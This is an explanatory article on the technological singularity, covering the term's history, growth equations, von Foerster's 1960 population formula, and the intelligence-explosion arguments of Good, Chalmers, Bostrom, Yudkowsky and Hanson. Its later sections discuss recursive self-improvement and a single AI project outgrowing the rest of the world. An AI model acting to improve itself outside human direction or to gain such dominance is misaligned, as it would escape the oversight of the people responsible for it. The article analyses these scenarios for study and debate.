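# The technological singularity: what would count as evidence for or against it

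## What is meant by a technological singularity

The technological singularity is a hypothetical break in history after which technology changes far faster than before, or in ways people cannot predict. In the best-known version, artificial intelligence (AI) causes the break. Machines become better than people at designing machines, the machines they design are better still, and human engineers no longer take part. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers shaped the idea between the 1950s and the 1990s. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a wide readership in 2005, and in 2026 several heads of AI companies declared that the break had begun. Some pointed to large groups of AI agents as a sign. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run programs or send messages, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text.

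People who use the word mean different things by it, and an observation that supports one meaning can count against another.

### Where the word came from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops having a finite value. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of Kurzweil's (2005) book on the technological singularity, gives the example of y = 1/x, where y grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Physicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density.

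The first known use of "singularity" to describe human history is in *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) long obituary of his friend, the mathematician. In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation between them about the ever faster progress of technology, which made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" in its history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Ulam does not make clear which of the two men chose the word, although later writers, including Kurzweil, quote the sentence as von Neumann's own.

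The statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined it as a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Most authors now call Good's machine a superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess, or in several separate fields, is not a superintelligence.

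Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, applied Ulam's word "singularity" to the kind of machine Good had described. By his own account, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints under *Singularity*, he first said "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, comparing the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. Part of his complaint, as a novelist, was that he could no longer write a believable interstellar future, and that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep its world intelligible.

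*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk given at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, is the text that most later authors cite. It predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Enthusiasts had already been making that prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." In notes he added in 2003, which appear in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found that range reasonable, and about four years of it remain.

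Vernor Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks of computers and their users might "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity; interfaces might link people and computers so closely that together they count as superhumanly intelligent; or biologists might improve the human brain. As a singularity approached, he expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, eventually causing true technological unemployment, and radical ideas to become commonplace ever sooner. If no singularity was coming, he expected the performance curves of computer hardware to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design work needed for further improvement. Few authors on either side have stated so plainly what would count against their view, although several of his signs could appear for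 other reasons. For example, automation can destroy jobs without leading to a singularity.

Kurzweil defines the singularity more broadly, as a period in which change is so fast, and its effects so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life, largely because people merge with their machines. In a Q&A about his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he put the date at 2045.

### Four claims under one name

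Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, identified nine meanings of the term in the literature in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). One is nearly the opposite of the others, defining the singularity as the moment when change is fastest and begins to slow. Most of the dispute is about four claims.

According to the accelerating change thesis, advances in technology speed up further advances, so each period brings more change than the last. This does not require superintelligence or any special event. If the thesis is true, measures such as the price of computing should follow long, smooth curves, with no sudden change in trend when human-level AI arrives.

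Good's claim of an intelligence explosion is that machines will improve machines and capability will rise very fast. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, though authors disagree about how strong or autonomous the loop must be to count. A loose definition already covers programmers who let an AI model write code for its successor, while a strict one requires the system to redesign itself without human help. Authors also disagree about what the loop must include. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, the research group Forethought separates a loop that improves only software from loops that also need better chip technology or more chip factories, and it expects the software loop to close first. In every version, the claim predicts a break when machines take over the work of improving machines. The record before then may look ordinary, so Sandberg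 remarks that long historical data series can probably neither support nor refute the claim.

A third claim is that people cannot foresee what minds greater than theirs will do, so forecasters cannot predict what happens after such minds appear. Vinge held this view, and he did not think fast progress was enough for a singularity: "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without superhuman minds, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. The claim is hard to test. Failed forecasts would fit it, but forecasts fail for many reasons, and unpredictability does not imply any particular rate of growth.

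The claim of explosive economic growth is that output will start doubling in months or a few years, whereas the world economy has recently taken decades to double. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines become cheap enough to replace human workers instead of just assisting them. Manufacturers can build more machines to meet demand, while a human worker takes two decades to grow up, and the economy in the model then doubles in months. The machines only need to match people, so explosive growth could happen without superintelligence. A superintelligence confined to a few laboratories could also exist for some time before it measurably affected national output.

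Superintelligence could also arrive without acceleration. Sandberg gives the example of machine ability that rises at a constant rate from far below the human level. Observers notice little while the machines are far behind, then see them pass from ordinary to brilliant human ability and beyond. Because that range is narrow, the change looks abrupt even though progress has not sped up. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but argued against any runaway improvement.

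The term does not specify how long the transition takes. In his 2003 notes, Vinge counted both a "hard takeoff", which takes a few hundred hours, and a "soft takeoff", which takes decades, perhaps more than a century, as routes into the singularity.

### Where the claims conflict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people blur these ideas together. He distinguished three schools: accelerating change, the "event horizon" of unpredictability, and the intelligence explosion. He gave each a modest core claim and a strong one. The core claims are that technological progress speeds up further progress, that smarter minds would make the future stranger, and that smarter minds could also make themselves smarter. These claims support one another.

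The strong versions of these claims tend to contradict one another. Accelerating change holds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so future inventions can be dated fairly precisely. The event horizon claim is that the future after smarter-than-human intelligence is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence explosion claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that this happens at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. If smarter-than-human AI arrives before then, the forecaster contradicts the event horizon by claiming to outguess that AI, and the intelligence explosion by assuming that it will not speed up chip design.

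Unpredictability conflicts less with the other claims than it seems to. Yudkowsky illustrates the event horizon with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Predicting its moves requires playing as well as it does, but a weak player could still have predicted that it would win. Similarly, one might forecast a surge in research output without knowing what the research will find. Smooth acceleration and an intelligence explosion are harder to reconcile because they imply different data. An exponential trend that continues unchanged while AI takes over AI research favours smooth acceleration, and a lasting upward bend from that trend favours an explosion. Citing an unbroken exponential trend as proof of an intelligence explosion therefore confuses the two claims.

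### Growth in one formula

One equation covers most of the disagreement about speed:

dS/dt = c × S^p

Here S is the level of whatever is growing (technology, machine capability, economic output), and dS/dt is its rate of change. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly growth depends on the level already reached. Sandberg's survey uses the same equation with other letters, and many of the models he reviews reduce to it or behave like it.

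Each doubling of S takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, because the step from 2S to 4S is twice as large as the step from S to 2S and the process covers it 2^p times as fast. If p is 1, growth is proportional to S and every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed factor, which makes the growth hyperbolic. If p is below 1, S still rises, but more and more slowly relative to its size.

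Suppose that the first doubling takes 12 months:

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 17 months | 12 months | 8.5 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 12 months | 4.2 months |
| Size after three years | 5 times | 8 times | 68 times |

In the right-hand column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, and the formula reaches infinity at the end of that period. The middle column stays finite at every date. It also has no break, because the point where an exponential curve seems to turn upward depends on the scale of the axes. Kurzweil writes of technology approaching the "knee of the curve", but he concedes that growth rates stay finite throughout. He calls the change a singularity because of how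 extreme it looks to unenhanced humans.

A jump in c can also produce a sharp speed-up, even if p is not above 1. If an exponential process goes from doubling every 12 months to doubling every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in the next year instead of twofold, but growth is exponential both before and after the change. Hanson's economy behaves roughly this way, since he does not assume that technological progress speeds up as the economy grows. The chain reaction in Yudkowsky's account is also only exponential if each round of improvement takes equally long. Hyperbolic growth requires the further assumption that the rounds get shorter, which Vinge made when he wrote of new intelligences appearing on a "still-shorter time scale".

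Early on, the cases are hard to tell apart. At p = 1.1, the first three doublings take 12, 11.2 and 10.4 months, which would look like steady exponential growth in noisy data, yet the formula reaches infinity after about 15 years. Other curves fall between these cases. Kurzweil favours "double exponential" growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so doubling times shrink towards zero but the total never becomes infinite. Sandberg points out that this result depends on assuming that computing resources grow at their own fixed rate. If growing knowledge also increased those resources, Kurzweil's model would reach infinity at a finite date.

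The unit of measurement also matters. Walsh objects that there is no agreed scale for intelligence, and that exponential growth becomes a straight line if one measures the logarithm instead. This objection is sound for exponential growth but weaker for hyperbolic growth, because if a quantity goes to infinity in 41 months, so does its logarithm. Still, anyone who claims that AI capability is doubling needs to specify which quantity they are measuring.

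No real process reaches infinity, because limits on energy, materials or the time it takes to run an experiment would stop it first. Sandberg found few authors, if any, who think otherwise. Some growth economists have rejected every p above 1 because it implies infinite knowledge in finite time, which is impossible. Sandberg replies that a model can describe the present and the near future well and fail later. Physicists likewise treat the singularities in theories of gravity as marking where the theory stops applying. The claim at issue is therefore that growth speeds up a great deal and stays fast for long enough to matter. In the example above, a process with p = 1.5 that hit a hard limit after three years would have grown 68-fold by then, while the exponential one would have grown eightfold.

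## The argument from the long history of acceleration

Growth with p above 1 has happened before. Over most of the past two thousand years, each doubling of the world's population took less time than the last. Estimates of world output follow a similar pattern. A forecaster in 1700 who expected the next three centuries to resemble the previous ten would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and some authors think that anyone who now expects growth of a few percent a year forever is making the same mistake. If they are right, a break from current growth needs no special cause, because the long-run trend already leads to one.

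### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends the accelerating change thesis back to biological evolution. In both evolution and technology, each stage builds on the results of the one before. Engineers, for example, use existing computers to design new ones. In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in 2001.

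Kurzweil's mathematical model assumes that the computing power a dollar buys, V, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows exponentially, because its growth rate is proportional to its own level. Kurzweil then multiplies that rate by the money people spend on computing, N, and assumes that N also grows exponentially, which makes the growth of knowledge double exponential.

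He takes two dates from curves of this kind. By 2029 he expects computers to pass the Turing test, by holding a typed conversation in which a judge cannot tell them from a person. By 2045, his date for the singularity, he expects the machine intelligence built in a single year to be about a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. Choosing a threshold a thousand times lower would make that date several years earlier.

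To cover the ages before computers, Kurzweil plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, including the first mammals, upright walking, farming and printing. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how long it took until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line, with the gaps between milestones shrinking from hundreds of millions of years to a few decades.

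The weakness of this argument is the choice of milestones. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, is sympathetic to the idea of a singularity but warns, citing the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, against data selection in such plots. People remember the recent past in more detail, and that alone can produce the line. Suppose an author picks five events from between 10 and 100 years ago, five from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on back. If the events are evenly spread on the logarithmic scale, each gap is about 37% of the age of the event that opens it. The points then fall on a straight line, whatever the actual pace of change. The line also has to run towards the present, because the axis measures distance from the present. A list drawn up in 1900 by the same rule would have shown the gaps shrinking to nothing around 1900.

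Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists that other people had compiled, including an encyclopaedia's, and they all slope the same way. This addresses the suspicion that he chose events to suit his thesis, but not the bias towards recent events, since all fifteen compilers were looking back from nearly the same date. The price of computing is stronger evidence because engineers measured it at the time. That series supports accelerating change, but it shows no break in the trend.

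Theodore Modis, a physicist whose own milestone lists are among the fifteen, objects that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential. He argues that real growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which starts out like an exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate is r × (1 − N/L), where r is the initial rate, N the current level and L the ceiling. At 1% of the ceiling, growth still runs at 99% of its initial rate, and at 10% it runs at 90%, so the ceiling is very hard to detect early on. Modis estimates that after the "knee", where Kurzweil expects growth to explode, the level can rise only another hundredfold.

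Kurzweil accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new technology takes over as the old one levels off. In computing, electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Oil production in the United States, a standard example against him, now partly supports him. It peaked in 1970 and fell for decades, as a bell-shaped history of a finite resource would suggest, until shale drilling carried it past the old peak in 2018. A successor is not guaranteed, though. The moon landing of 1969 led to no crewed flights to the planets. S-curves therefore do not settle the argument, but a fall in the growth rate of computing power per dollar that lasted through a change of technology would count against Kurzweil.

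### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson sees the record as a few long periods of steady growth with abrupt jumps between them. In the earlier equation, this means p stays at 1 and c jumps. Hutter quotes Hanson's figures for how long the world economy took to double in each period. The last two rows below apply the two past jumps to the present economy.

| Period | Doubling time | Speed-up over the period before |
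|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |
| Next period, if the jump matches the last one | 3 months | 60 times |
| Next period, if it matches the one before | about 3 weeks | about 280 times |

According to Hutter, Hanson suggested a doubling of economic output every month or possibly every week. Monthly doubling would require a jump whose size falls between those of the two past jumps, while weekly doubling would require a larger jump than either. Hutter also sketches a milder, tenfold speed-up, in which computers come to dominate the economy and output doubles every year and a half, as computing power did.

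Two jumps are a very small sample from which to infer the size of a third. The single figure for industry also leaves out changes in the growth rate within that period. Doubling every 15 years means growing 4.7% a year, which was roughly the world economy's rate in the decades after the Second World War. Growth has since slowed to about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes about 23 years.

The idea is also hard to test because growth within each period is exponential, so a jump cannot be predicted from the figures that precede it. An economist measuring farm output in 1700 would have had no reason to expect factories, and another century of steady growth from today would not rule out a jump at the end of it. The growth modes do show that such a jump is possible, since the world economy has already changed its growth rate by a factor of ten or more twice.

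### The formula that reached infinity in November 2026

A smooth hyperbolic curve makes firmer predictions. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-American physicist at the University of Illinois, published one in the journal *Science* with his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from flies because they communicate and form coalitions, so that a larger population may be better at keeping itself alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the number of people, N:

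dN/dt = a × N^(1 + 1/k)

This is the equation from the previous section with p = 1 + 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t is the date and t₀ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The three researchers fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. The typical error was about 7%. The decimal fraction falls in mid-November, and the day they named, Friday 13 November 2026, was also von Foerster's birthday, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) pointed out.

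Since k is almost 1, p is almost 2, and the formula puts the population at roughly 180 billion divided by the number of years left, so each doubling takes half the remaining time. The next table compares the formula's values at the start of each year with the actual totals. The actual totals for 1960 and 2026 are from Pielke's *Doomsday Friday* (2026), and the round billions up to 1987 are from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

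| Year | Population by the formula | Real population | Yearly growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 billion | about 1 billion | 0.4% |
| 1927 | 1.9 billion | 2 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |
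| 2026 | 205 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

For three decades after the formula was published, the actual population was slightly larger than it predicted. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that this was still true in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. The historian Alan MacEachern, in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the population began to fall behind the formula around 1993. Textbooks in genetics, ecology and demography cited the formula through the 1980s, usually at face value.

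The underlying pattern of growth had changed long before then. According to IBTimes UK, world population growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963, when the formula required only a little over 1.5%. The actual population had moved ahead of the formula's and stayed ahead through some thirty years of slowing growth. Comparing totals would therefore not have exposed the formula's failure until the 1990s, but comparing growth rates could have exposed it by about 1980, when the formula required more than 2% a year and the actual rate had dropped below that. In general, growth rates are a better test of claims of acceleration than totals.

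### Why the fit held and why it failed

A curve with three adjustable numbers can fit 24 rough estimates by luck, but in this case there is also a plausible mechanism. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) lists several later models of population and technology that reach infinity at a finite date. The easiest to follow is the economist Michael Kremer's, from 1993. In his model, more people have more ideas, so the growth rate of technology rises in proportion to the population. Before industry, better technology mostly meant more food, which allowed more children to survive, so the population kept pace with technology. The growth rate of the population was therefore proportional to the population itself. That gives p = 2, almost exactly the value von Foerster's group had obtained from the data without this theory.

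The second step of the loop failed in the twentieth century, when more technology and food no longer produced more people. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller and Columbia universities, said von Foerster had described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding. Dean Spears, an economic demographer at the University of Texas, told Popular Science that the formula rested on a misunderstanding of where population growth came from. Families had not been having many more children. Sanitation, better nutrition and the germ theory of disease had kept more of the children alive, and death rates can fall only so far. Once most children survive, parents tend to have fewer. Pielke also attributes smaller families to rising incomes, longer schooling and the move to cities.

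The 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", a means of holding the population constant, and calculated that the birth rate would have to fall by about half. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly because couples chose smaller families. But the population is still growing, and the United Nations projects that it will peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

The date was also less certain than the margin of five and a half years implied. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, reports a reasonably good fit with infinity around 2100 and k at 1.17. The fit was judged by eye, but the point is sound, because a later t₀ and a larger k partly cancel out when both can vary. A margin calculated within a model also doesn't account for the chance that the model will stop applying, as this one did.

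It is unclear how seriously von Foerster meant any of it. He had trained as a magician, and MacEachern's *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* describes how he wrote a withering reply to a letter about the paper, then learned shortly before publication that the letter was a joke. Other letters to *Science* called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and he defended the mathematics against them. When the predicted day came, researchers gathered for a "Doomsday Conference" in a Viennese palace. Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) reports that the failed forecast drew a good deal of laughter and that many attendees had AI on their minds.

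### World output and the slowdown since the 1960s

World output can accelerate even if population does not, so the argument survived the failure of one population curve. In a 2020 paper for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, from 10,000 BC to 2019. He included random shocks, so that a run of good or bad decades could shift the whole path. The median date at which the fitted model reached infinity was 2047. In such a model, the slow growth of recent decades counts as a run of bad luck that delays the explosion but does not prevent it. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable in the long run and might collapse as well as explode, rather than as a literal prediction.

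Tom Davidson's 2021 report for the same organisation explains the slowdown. He asked whether world output might grow by more than 30% a year at some time before 2100, which would mean doubling in under three years. The evidence against this is that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for about 150 years. Davidson explains both the old acceleration and its end in the way Kremer's loop suggests. Growth sped up as long as extra output led to extra people, and it stopped speeding up when families began to have fewer children. He considered explosive growth plausible if AI systems could do the work of people, because extra output could then lead to extra workers again.

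If the slowdown is bad luck, as Roodman treats it, growth should return to the old curve on its own, and each further decade at 3% makes that less likely. William Nordhaus's tests on recent economic data showed little sign of an approaching break. If the slowdown has a cause, as in Davidson's account, slow growth should continue until that cause goes away. Davidson's account fits the fall in fertility better, but it makes the forecast conditional on what AI does.

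Thin data weaken both fits. Population figures for the centuries before 1500 rest on scattered counts, chiefly from Rome and China, and on guesses about how many people the land could feed. Early output figures are largely these population figures multiplied by an assumed income per person near subsistence, so they follow the population curve and add little independent support. Errors this large make it hard to distinguish a smooth hyperbola from Hanson's jumps or from a single sharp bend around 1800.

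Population growth has accelerated over the long run, even if the early counts are poor. The world's population doubled in the 47 years between 1927 and 1974. If it had grown at that pace since the time of Christ, it would have doubled more than 40 times, or increased over a trillionfold, so growth in the distant past must have been much slower. Only the form of the acceleration is in doubt, but forecasts depend on that form.

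Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slowing population growth cancelled an approaching singularity, and that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers. He calls the argument very speculative and credits most of the good ideas to Paul Christiano (SSC Podcast, 2019). Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's safety plans under a similar assumption. They cite research on economic growth models and find it plausible that automated research will produce more and better AI systems, which then automate more research, in a runaway loop.

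The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom Kendiukhov quotes, hold that an infinity in such a formula signals that the old law of growth will give way to another. World population fits that reading, except that the change came about sixty years before the date in the formula and growth slowed. A hyperbolic past is therefore evidence that growth once fed on itself and could not continue unchanged, but it doesn't show whether the next regime will be faster or slower. The feedback loop in the old data depended on births, while a new one would have to depend on chips and software, and population counts from before 1960 contain no information about those.

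## The argument from machines that improve machines

In the feedback loop I. J. Good described, growth would come from machines designing better machines, not from births. Nobody has observed such a loop from start to finish, so there is no growth curve to extend. The case for an intelligence explosion therefore rests on reasoning about what a capable designer can do.

### Good's inference

The core of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* is a passage of three sentences that leaves some steps to the reader. In full, the inference goes like this:

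1. People build a machine that far surpasses them at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer in turn, so it can repeat the step.
5. If every machine does what it can, intelligence rises far above the human level.

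I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from building a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including design. His definition guarantees one improvement, because such a machine could design better machines than people can, but it does not guarantee that the improvements will continue. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this repetition is only implicit in Good's text. Each new machine might improve on its maker by less than the one before, so the improvements could continue forever and still add up to only a small gain.

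Good also treated design as if it required only thought. Building an AI system today requires experiments on scarce chips, and even a more intelligent designer has to wait for the results.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is his label for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

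1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, which is much slower than most believers in a singularity expect. Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

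For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it faster. For the second premise, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can improve, such as machine learning. Biological reproduction is an example of a method that doesn't qualify, because it produces human-level intelligence every day but no one knows how to improve it to produce geniuses.

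The third premise contains Good's explosion. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some margin. Chalmers argues that it can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same margin, that the successor can do the same, and that enough such steps lead to superintelligence. This requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

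In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point. If every generation gained 10%, the forty-ninth would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point, on whatever scale gives those percentages meaning. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems are not better designers. His argument requires the thesis to hold only for some workable class of systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

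The argument can also be made about an ability narrower than general intelligence. Chalmers offers a version in which an ability such as programming is used to improve itself, and other abilities improve with it. An explosion in programming ability would then bring an explosion only in those other abilities. He finds such a link more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on the paper. He called the proportionality thesis the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. He also relayed a parody from a teacher in a Berkeley audience, in which a "superteacher" who surpasses all existing teachers would also be better at teaching teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion". This has not happened, presumably because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who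 teach 10% better, and because pupils' brains limit the gains. Someone who accepts Good's argument has to explain why machine design is different. One possible answer is that a designer can change the machine's architecture, while a teacher has to work with the brain the pupil already has.

In each premise, a "defeater" is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources, and motivational ones, such as a decision to stop. These exceptions make the conclusion easier to defend but harder to test. If a chip shortage stalled progress, it would count as a defeater and so wouldn't refute his argument, but anyone who had used the argument to forecast superintelligence would have been wrong.

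The argument so far does not establish how fast machines would improve. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an argument he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of design work, and AI systems running on those computers take over the design work. The first doubling takes two years, but the designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. The whole infinite series fits into four years. Hutter considers this the most compelling argument for a singularity. However, it assumes that everything involved in making a faster chip, including work at the factory, speeds up along with the designers' thinking.

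### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, put speed at the centre in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving an AI system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve further. At first, the effort comes from human engineers. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, most of it comes from the system itself, so the effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent.

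His ratio fits the growth equation from the first section. If effort grows as I^a, where I is the system's intelligence, and difficulty grows as I^b, then the exponent p equals a − b. Suppose effort is proportional to intelligence, so a is 1. If difficulty stays constant, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, p is 0 and the system improves by the same amount every year, even though it does all the work itself. Hyperbolic growth requires difficulty to fall as the system improves, or effort to grow faster than intelligence, which could happen if a better system also runs faster and in more copies.

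Bostrom gave two reasons to expect that machines would be easy to improve around the human level. By the time someone writes human-level software, there may be enough spare computing power to run it much faster or in many copies, and such a system could quickly absorb everything people have written. He expected the transition, once it started, to be explosive. But the spare computing power and the existing text would both be used up, so his reasons support a burst of progress better than sustained acceleration.

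### The premise that carries the weight

The arguments of Good, Chalmers and Bostrom all require that the returns on reinvested intelligence not fall too fast. Chalmers supports this mainly by arguing that small differences in people's design ability tend to produce much larger differences in what they design. He compares Alan Turing with an average person. Their abilities are close on any scale that also includes mice, yet Turing helped to invent the computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. If small advantages have such large effects among people, a machine 10% better than its makers might produce a successor more than 10% better than itself.

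The observation is sound, but the thesis concerns the intelligence of the designed system, and Turing's computer had very little. The comparison shows that a small difference in ability can determine whether an invention happens at all, which is common at the start of a field. It is weaker evidence about the thousandth improvement to an existing design. Turing also built on other people's mathematics and engineering, so some of what the example attributes to him was their work.

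Chalmers's second reply to the worry about diminishing returns was that a more intelligent designer could leap to a different and better kind of design, whereas an ordinary engineer works in small steps and gets stuck when every small change makes the design worse. This "hill-leaping" may well happen, but nobody knows how the better designs are distributed, or whether successive leaps would get longer or shorter. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the premise needs far more support than its defenders have given it.

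### One system or a whole economy

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson debated the intelligence explosion in 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Both thought AI could bring growth far faster than today's, but they disagreed about where it would happen. Yudkowsky expected that a single AI project, possibly a small one, could reach self-improvement first and outgrow the rest of the world in weeks or less. Hanson expected many firms to improve machines together, trading and copying each other's advances, so that the whole economy would speed up and no single project would leave it behind.

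Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how much of intelligence comes from a few deep insights. If a few insights matter most, the team that finds the last one can pull ahead on its own. If intelligence consists mostly of many small pieces of knowledge and skill, no team can produce them all, and teams do better by buying or copying from others than by working alone. In support of the first view, Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet people have gone to the moon. Hanson answered that people owe their success largely to culture, which lets each generation build on what others have learned, so he thought the example was better evidence for the importance of sharing.

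Hanson also told Chalmers that superintelligence would be nothing special, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would bring humanity to that level anyway. Chalmers replied that a gain of three IQ points a decade adds up to only 90 points in 300 years, well short of the gap between a human and a mouse.

Developments since then have mostly supported Hanson's view. Building a leading model has required enormous investment and a large part of the world's written text, which would be surprising if a small team with the right idea could do it. The leaders also haven't moved far ahead of everyone else. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that openly available models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. But Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens after a system can do its own research, and no system has reached that point. Developers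 may also share less before then. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 of them expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems with the most advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

### The argument in 2026

Earlier authors wrote about a hypothetical machine, but more recent ones write about AI systems that already do part of the work of improving AI. They also limit the feedback loop to software, because an improved system can start work on its successor immediately, whereas better chips have to be manufactured first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argued that software improvements on existing chips might be enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

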